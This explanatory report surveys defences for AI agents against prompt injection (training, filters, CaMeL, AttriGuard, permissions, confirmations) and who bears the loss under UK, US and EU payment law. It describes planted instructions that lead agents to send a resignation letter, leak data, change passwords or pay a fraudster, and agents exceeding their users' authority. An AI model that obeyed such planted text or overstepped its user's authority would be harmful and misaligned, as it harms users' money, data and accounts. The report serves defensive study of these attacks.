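Under a ranking of instructions, the model should ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a caterer and write to nobody else. A planted instruction to copy in a stranger conflicts with that request, so the model should ignore it. But if the user asks only for a reply to the caterer, the agent can follow both instructions, and the rule, taken literally, allows the planted one. The ranking then protects the user only if a higher-ranking rule forbids the model to follow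 instructions in tool results.

OpenAI's training exercises pair a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a lower-ranking message that tries to override it. A second model writes this message, tries it on the model in training and revises it. A short program then checks whether the answer followed the higher-ranking instruction. In some exercises the information isn't secret and the model fails if it refuses to give it, so it can't score well by refusing every request that mentions a password.

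The training raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model did as well as before on science questions but slightly worse in conversation, where its answers won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model's, down from 71%. Many of the tests set a developer's rules against a user, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would resist theft by a web page.

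### OpenAI's search for attacks on Atlas

Developers also train models on examples of attacks, which helps most if they find the attacks before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search for attacks on the company's AI browser.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times. It has an advantage over real attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

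In one attack the search found, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Some attacks took dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human testing or outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it.

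OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much the update helped. The company doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved and says that the nature of the attacks makes firm guarantees difficult. It aims to find new attacks sooner and make them harder to carry out.

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), thinks such testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". The search seems to have caught more than obvious failures, since it found attacks that human testers had missed. But Eriksen is right that the basic weakness remains, because the model still has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

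### Filters

A filter inspects outside content before the agent acts on it, and removes or flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. He et al. compared several filters on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defence, about 17% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks. PIGuard, a model trained to recognise injections, cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 35% of ordinary tasks. PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose language model to delete planted instructions, cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks.

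A filter therefore need not make an agent much less useful, but a false alarm can block a message the agent needs. These tests also used a fixed list of attacks, but attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Other designs assume that some attacks will fool the model. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who restrict agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". They think the better security justifies making agents less useful.

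Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) makes this trade by deciding what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted content. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

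1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that will fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the text, so a planted instruction cannot make it add a step.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if the email fools it.
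4. The software tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the email carries a similar tag.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the tags against a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

In 2023, Willison proposed the separation into two models. The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in that proposal. A planted instruction could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so a correct plan would still send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch this.

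In independent tests, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed. In tests by He and colleagues, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 58% to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 37% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Tasks on Gemini took an average of 165 seconds, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The competing system let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks.

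CaMeL's policies account for some of its failed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL succeeded in only 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks with its policies switched on, because the rules were so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it with five models on professional tasks that several agents carried out together. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a separate security test, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had switched off its data-flow policies, so the complete system might complete fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the security test even without CaMeL, though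 Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers might do better.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

The attacks that still succeeded in that test passed from one agent to another. Each agent treated the content it had fetched as untrusted, but when it included that content in a request to a second agent, the latter treated the whole request as its user's words. Protecting each agent individually was therefore not enough. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded, but the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

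A fixed plan can also include choices that depend on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer, where the planner has to prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Misleading content on the screen could not add actions to the plan, but it could influence which of the planned actions the agent took, for example by sending it to a malicious website.

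CaMeL also handles some requests poorly. If a user asks an agent to carry out a shared to-do list, the planner would have to read the list to know what to plan. And if a user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction planted in the email can still make the reading model write a false summary.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about systems that expect ordinary users to do this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) add in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole task, such as that a security team's agent must resolve or pass on every incident before it finishes. It may also detect a violation only after the agent has done most of the work. Their extension checks the complete plan before the agent starts.

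### AttriGuard: testing what caused an action

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, lets the agent read outside content while it plans, then tests whether the user's request or the content caused each action.

When the agent proposes an action, AttriGuard holds it back and uses a language model to make a weakened copy of the outside content. The copy keeps the facts but turns commands into reports. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. AttriGuard then has the agent choose again with the same request and record of past actions, but with the weakened copy in place of the original.

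If the agent still proposes the same action after reading a weakened copy of the outside text, the user's request was probably reason enough for it, so AttriGuard allows it. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks it. If the agent chooses the same tool but the details differ, another model judges whether the action still fits the request. An approved action uses the details from the original text, so the weakened copy doesn't degrade the agent's work.

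He and colleagues define the quantity they are trying to detect as the "control effect" of the outside content on an action $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the action after reading the original content, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the content supplied facts but could not steer the agent. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of forwarding a file after reading a web page, but would have a 1% chance without the page's influence. The control effect is about 4.5, using natural logarithms. If the chance without the page's influence were 80%, the control effect would be about 0.12. Commercial models usually don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the agent proposes the action again in the second run.

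None of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard on any of the four models tested. The agents generally completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without a defence, but Llama 3.3's completion rate on travel tasks, which could need up to 18 actions, fell by roughly 20%. Tasks took about three times as long as they did without a defence, but far less time than with CaMeL.

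The researchers then let an automated attacker study the defence and make up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Allowing 500 attempts did not raise the Gemini figure. In every successful attack, the agent visited a website that could plausibly have helped with the user's task. None of these attacks was a theft, but they show that AttriGuard has trouble when the attacker's aim resembles something the user might want.

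AttriGuard does not guarantee protection. Its tests left out attacks that only change the agent's written answer, and fully delegated tasks such as the shared to-do list. A user who delegates a lot to a shared document will therefore get less protection than the test results suggest. In one test, a milder weakening setting raised the completion rate from 71% to 76% but let 12% of attacks through.

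### Limiting what the agent can reach

Users can make some attacks harmless by giving the agent less access. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode when a task doesn't require an account, and otherwise suggests signing in only to the sites the task needs. A logged-out agent cannot open the user's mailbox or order with a card saved at a shop. Staying logged out doesn't hinder an agent looking up a library's opening hours, but it prevents the agent from answering email. It also doesn't protect anything the user has typed into the conversation.

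Narrow permissions limit an agent to the tools and files its task requires. An agent that summarises bank transactions doesn't need to send money, so its developer can leave out the payment tool. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, the attack required a tool or file that the user's task didn't. Perfectly chosen permissions could therefore prevent about two-thirds of these attacks without affecting the task. They would not prevent the rest, such as an attack that redirects a payment when the user has asked the agent to pay a bill.

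The difficult part is choosing an agent's permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a way to enforce them with seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core software that controls what each program may do. In the experiment, each task's permissions came from the AgentDojo benchmark's own solution to that task, but users have no such solution for their own requests.

Letting the agent choose its tools in advance can make it much less useful while removing only a fairly small risk. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a filter of this kind on banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. The paper attributes this fall to the model's failure to follow the filter's instructions, so other models might do better. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, an agent using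 Progent, which applies detailed rules to the use of tools, completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, and 3.8% of attacks succeeded.

### Limiting what can leave

Restricting an agent's outgoing channels can prevent a theft even after the model has obeyed a planted instruction. The simplest restriction is to block a channel such as email completely, but an assistant that cannot send email is not much use for correspondence. Allowing all email is too loose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a planted instruction can then make the agent put sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message. A better rule considers both the data and the recipient. For example, it could let the agent send a report to colleagues who already have access to it, but not to a stranger.

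Web requests also need limits, such as those in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, though these somewhat hinder tasks that depend on live websites. None of these restrictions would stop an agent from using the user's money to buy something from an approved shop.

A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody detects the attack. It should cover the total as well as each purchase, because an agent that can spend $50 at a time can still spend $1,000 in 20 purchases. A list of approved recipients blocks transfers to strangers, but an approved merchant can still sell the user something overpriced, as the tests of payment mandates showed. Both defences also block some legitimate payments. A $100 limit would stop an agent from booking most flights, and a fixed list would prevent the first payment to a new plumber.

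### Keeping passwords away from the model

If a website works with 1Password, the password manager can sign Claude in without showing it the password, and the user has to do little more than approve.

Hiding a password from the agent works only if the agent can't get it some other way. In the attack on Comet, the agent read a saved login directly from the 1Password vault, so hiding the password only while filling in a form would not have helped. For coding agents, a separate program can hold an access key and add it to requests to an approved service, so the key never enters the agent's context.

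The agent can still misuse an account once it is logged in. The defence introduced in *The Same Zero* let through only three of 576 attacks, but all three changed the user's password, which can lock the user out. Developers can reduce this risk by denying agents access to password and recovery settings, which few everyday tasks require.

### Asking the user to confirm

Asking the user to confirm can stop an irreversible action. In OpenAI's resignation example, the user would almost certainly have refused to send the letter if they had first seen it and the chief executive's address. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and advises users to check what information the action will share. Ordinary software should control when confirmation is required, because a model that follows a planted instruction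 may also skip the confirmation.

However, people tire of these requests, a problem CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison warns that users who see too many approval boxes may start saying yes to everything. To show that tiredness affects even careful people, he cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Willison doesn't measure this effect, but in the II-Bench tests, three real users approved about 70% or more of the harmful requests they saw.

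Users may also not see what they are approving. A confirmation box that reads "Send email to Dana?" may leave out the attached customer list. If the agent writes the description itself, a planted instruction may influence the wording. The box should therefore show the recipient, amount and full contents taken directly from the pending action. Even then, data can leave through a web search or another action that doesn't require approval because it is considered low-risk.

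Asking less often might help users pay attention. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measure how many tasks an agent completes with a limited number of approvals:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

According to the paper on Prudentia, an agent that takes data-flow rules into account when planning, earlier studies compared secure agents unfairly with undefended ones. Those studies allowed secure agents no human approvals, but in effect allowed undefended agents an unlimited number. In that comparison, data-flow rules reduced task completion by up to 30%. If both kinds of agent have to ask before risky actions, the rules have an advantage, because an agent can skip asking when an action provably complies with them. In AgentDojo tests, basic rules cut the number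 of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier secure agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of content instead of each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and let the agent carry them all out. That saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a planted task in the email approves that task too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals and assumed people would grant them, so their results don't show whether people make better decisions when agents ask less often.

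Asking the user to confirm an action is probably most useful when the action is rare and has serious consequences, such as paying a new recipient or changing a password. An agent that asked before every step would be tedious to supervise and could not work while its user was asleep.

### Which defence protects what

The table assumes that the user or developer has set up each defence properly and relies on it alone. In practice, they might combine a well-trained model with narrow permissions, a spending limit and confirmation for unusual payments.

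| Defence | Theft of data | Theft of credentials | Theft of money | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions and resist attacks | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Small in OpenAI's test of ranking |
| Filters | Stop many familiar attacks | Stop many familiar attacks | Stop many familiar attacks | From 3 to 23 points fewer tasks completed in the two examples |
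| CaMeL | Strong protection if policies cover the data | Strong protection if policies cover the credential | Blocks unplanned payments; policies can check recipients | About 13 to 23 points fewer tasks completed in most comparisons; slow |
| AttriGuard | Blocks most leaks the user's request doesn't explain | Same as for data | Same as for data | Usually few tasks lost; about three times slower |
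| Logged-out browsing | Protects accounts, but not the conversation | Keeps the agent out of mailboxes and online vaults | Keeps the agent away from bank sessions and stored cards | Rules out tasks that need an account |
| Narrow permissions | Help if the task doesn't need private data | Help if the agent can't reach keys, vaults or password settings | Help if the task doesn't need payments | Small if well chosen, severe if not |
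| Restricted outgoing channels | Strong protection, even if the model obeys the attacker | Stop leaks, but not misuse of a session | Little protection against bad purchases | Restrict email, sharing and web access |
| Spending limits and approved recipients | None | None | Cap the loss and block payments to strangers | Block some large or first-time payments |
| Passwords hidden from the model | Little | Protect the password, but not the session | Little once the agent is logged in | An extra approval at sign-in |
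| Confirmation | Stops a leak if the user sees what is leaving | Can stop a password change | Can stop a payment before it becomes irreversible | Interruptions and less unattended work |

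## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a very small business lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing a planted instruction to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account without the owner ever seeing the payment. Arzu Abbasova of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, describes this hypothetical case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026). If the invoice imitates one from a real supplier, the business still owes that supplier and may have to pay twice.

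UK banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they must also reimburse many customers whom a fraudster tricked into authorising a payment. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules for decisions made by people, and it is unclear whether either covers a payment that a fraudster tricked an AI agent into making.

### Whether the business authorised the payment

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer has agreed to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, but only in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may lose up to £35, or the full amount if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent with their login details.

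The bank's best argument is that the owner consented by setting up an agent to read and pay invoices. The order reached the bank through the agreed login, and the bank never saw the invoice or the planted instruction. It also sent the money to the account number in the order, which normally counts as carrying out the order correctly even when the number is wrong.

The owner can reply that agreeing to pay suppliers does not mean agreeing to pay whoever plants an instruction in an invoice. Abbasova distinguishes between permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. An owner who gave only the narrower permission has a good case that this payment fell outside it, especially if the bank knew about the limit. The case is weaker if the owner told only the agent about the limit, because the Regulations concern what the payer and the bank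 agreed.

If the owner denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly. A record of the correct login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority its user gave it. An agent can exceed that authority without a fraudster being involved, for example by inventing an account number.

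The owner may also have broken the bank's rules by giving the agent a login. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their login details safe, and they must follow any of the bank's terms that are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A British bank that banned every outside agent might therefore have to defend the ban as proportionate. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the terms of nine UK accounts used by small businesses did not mention outside agents. A bank could still rely on a general rule against sharing passwords.

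An agent might instead connect through a licensed payment initiation service, a company that sends payment orders to the customer's bank. The Regulations forbid such a company to change the payee or the amount the customer gave it. This would help an owner who had named the supplier's account, but not one who had left the agent to find the account on the invoice. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's financial regulator warned technology companies in November that their agents might need authorisation for payment services. The regulator also asked the firms it regulates to consider whether to accept payments ordered by agents, and what liabilities that could create.

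### Whether the fraudster deceived the customer

If the payment was authorised, the business can claim under the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so this business qualifies. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim (Freshfields, 2026). The sending bank can deduct up to £100, so the owner would get back at least £850 of a £950 payment. The scheme does not cover card payments, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad. After the cryptocurrency theft from Grok's Bankr wallet, for instance, the repayment came from the attacker.

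For a transfer to count as a scam under the scheme, a fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into making it. Abbasova points out that it is unclear from the rules how this applies when the fraudster manipulates software. The bank can argue that nobody deceived the owner, who never read the invoice and had no belief about the new bank details. An agent is not a consumer, and on this reading the owner has bought a faulty tool and should complain to its maker.

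The owner's best answer is that a business always acts through someone or something. The agent was doing a bookkeeper's job, and if a bookkeeper had copied the new bank details from the same invoice, the bank could hardly deny that the fraudster had deceived the business. The owner also believed that the agent was paying real suppliers, and the fraudster made that belief false.

To avoid refunding the payment as unauthorised, the bank has to treat the agent's decision as the owner's, but to avoid the reimbursement scheme, it has to say that deceiving the agent did not deceive the owner. These arguments are hard to reconcile, which makes the owner's case stronger than it looks when each rule is read alone. But consent and deception are separate legal tests, so a judge could accept both arguments and leave the owner with nothing. The dispute would probably go first to the Financial Ombudsman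 Service, which handles complaints from consumers and very small businesses and decides what is fair and reasonable in each case.

The owner would have a clearer claim if they had confirmed the payment on a phone without noticing the new payment details, because the fraudster would then have deceived a person. An owner can therefore lose protection by automating a task, even if they would have made the same mistake by hand.

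Warnings raise a similar problem, because an agent may click past one without its owner ever knowing about it. Banks usually check whether the recipient's name matches the account, and they can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignores a specific warning through gross negligence. If the agent ignored the warning, whether the owner was negligent probably depends on how sensible it was to let the agent click past warnings.

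The government may change these rules. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*, the Treasury consulted from 14 July to 6 October on a proposal to move much of the detail in the 2017 Regulations into the regulator's rulebook. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that the Treasury also asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents.

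### Handing over access in the United States

The same business would probably be worse off in the United States. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only accounts that people hold for personal or household purposes. Business transfers generally fall under state commercial law, under which a bank can often hold the customer to a payment if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

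The Electronic Fund Transfer Act may protect a household whose agent pays a fake plumber's bill. A consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card or login is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers, but the limit rises the longer the consumer waits and can eventually disappear. Regulation E, which implements the Act, defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by another person without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

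However, Regulation E excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave access to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds their instructions. If someone lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $50 and the relative takes $500, the cardholder bears the loss. The UK rules are less harsh, because the customer can at least argue that a payment beyond the agent's authority was unauthorised.

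It is unclear how this exclusion applies to software, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The answer depends on who initiated the transfer:

- **The consumer.** If the agent is only the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the transfer and cannot call it unauthorised.
- **The company running the agent.** The consumer gave this company the login, so the exclusion probably applies.
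- **The fraudster.** The consumer never gave the fraudster access, so the transfer is unauthorised and the bank bears most of the loss.

Consumers would argue that the fraudster initiated the payment. To agree, a court would have to attribute the payment to the person who wrote the planted instruction, even though it was made through the consumer's login. The bank would object that the consumer had given the agent access. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* cites a white paper's warning that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

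Several US banks have tried to settle through their terms whether a customer authorised an agent's actions. In November 2026, Citi added a section under which it treats whatever an outside agent does with a customer's login as authorised by the customer, even if the login is later "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". The section does not cover Citi's own agents. Digital Royalty reports that Citizens sent its customers a similar warning and that PNC changed its terms, though it could not find PNC's new wording.

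These terms cannot take away consumers' rights under the Act, because the Act forbids such waivers. For transfers by the agent itself, Citi's wording may add little to the exclusion in Regulation E. Citi's rule on leaked logins is more doubtful, because a consumer who gives an agent a password has not given it to a thief who later steals it from the agent. The official commentary also counts transfers as unauthorised when someone obtained access from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

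Card purchases follow somewhat different rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards offer different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. With a credit card, a shopper can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. Neither ground fits the overpriced kettle, and a debit card holder disputing it under Regulation E would face the objection that they benefited from the purchase.

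### Current and incoming EU rules

The UK's 2017 Regulations come from the EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), so the same question about authorisation arises in the EU. Ashurst notes that a payment is authorised under PSD2 only if the payer consented. A consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorised payment is normally capped at €50, again with exceptions for fraud and gross negligence. Banks and business customers can agree to drop some of these protections, although member states may treat microenterprises like consumers. PSD2 has no equivalent of the UK's general reimbursement scheme, so a customer whose payment is found to be authorised may have no further claim on the bank.

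In November 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation, which does not yet apply. Under the deal, banks would have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. This refund rule would not cover payment of a fake supplier's invoice.

Parliament's announcement of the deal also described payments that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised. That might help the business, since the planted instruction changed where the money went. The bank could answer that the fraudster changed only the invoice, and that nobody altered the complete payment order the agent then issued. The outcome would depend on whether "changing a payment" includes influencing the software that creates it.

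### What banks, agent makers and consumer advocates want

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents could increase scams and fraud. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks acknowledged in their report that consumers "are not sure whether they will be protected". They also warned that agents might steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

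The six banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. They also want a record of what the customer asked for and what the agent was authorized to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In the invoice case, this record could show whether the owner had limited the agent to verified accounts, but it would not settle who should pay if the owner had set no limits.

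US banks have been more direct with their own customers. In October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Digital Royalty reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America told customers that month that they were responsible for what outside agents did. Bank of America had joined the warning about unclear protection a month earlier.

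The banks reasonably complain that they can't inspect the agent or see what it has read, and that a customer who shares a login weakens the bank's own checks. But the customer usually can't inspect the model either. The model's maker is best placed to make it resist planted instructions, but the maker is outside the UK reimbursement scheme and so pays nothing under it.

Under their own terms, the companies that make agents bear little of the loss. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers in November 2026, lets ChatGPT buy things with a saved card after the user approves each purchase. According to Digital Royalty, OpenAI "does not assume any liability" for these purchases under its terms.

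OpenAI's general terms limit its liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could claim at most $240, even if the agent had lost thousands. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 227 of the 325 platforms it tracks. Consumer law in the UK and the EU restricts how far companies can rely on unfair terms, so the cap may not hold there.

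Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), an opinion piece written from the consumer's side, calls for AI developers, banks, merchants and regulators to share responsibility. It warns that people may be blamed "for trusting the very tools they were encouraged to use". A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered went further, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

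That rule would give makers a strong reason to improve their agents, but they would probably charge more or refuse to handle payments. It would also need an exception for users who gave reckless instructions. As a workable compromise, the bank might refund the customer quickly and then recover a share from the maker, much as the UK scheme makes the receiving bank pay half. Companies can also offer protection voluntarily. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists American Express's purchase protection for agents among the developments of 2026.

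### Remedies for stolen passwords and files

If a thief uses a stolen password to take money from a bank account, the rules on unauthorised payments apply. The victim is in a better position than the invoice owner, having given the thief no authority. The bank might still argue that letting an agent handle the password was grossly negligent.

No comparable scheme reimburses people for the loss of private messages, photographs or business documents. In the UK and the EU, their main remedy is a data protection claim against the controller, the organisation that decided how to use the personal data, or sometimes against a processor, a company that handled the data for the controller. Freshfields discusses both kinds of liability. If a company's AI support agent leaks customer records, the company is normally the controller, and the agent's maker may be a processor. The customers can claim even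 though they never used the agent.

Claimants have to show that the organisation broke the law and that they suffered harm as a result, and a successful theft doesn't prove either. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone doesn't show that security was inadequate. But it required the data controller to prove that its security was adequate, and accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. xAI could therefore find it difficult to defend the security of Grok's chats during the eleven weeks after Adversa reported the flaw. A maker that had tested its agent thoroughly and lost data to a completely new attack would have a better defence.

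Data protection law covers information about people, so it is of little use to a company whose agent leaks a price list or a product design. That company would usually have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker, and any liability cap in the contract would limit what it could recover. It could also sue the thief, if anyone could identify them.

The US has no general federal law that gives people a similar right to compensation. California lets residents claim a fixed sum, without proving a financial loss, when a business's poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data. An email address and its password can qualify if they give access to an account, but the questions someone asked a chatbot about their divorce probably would not.
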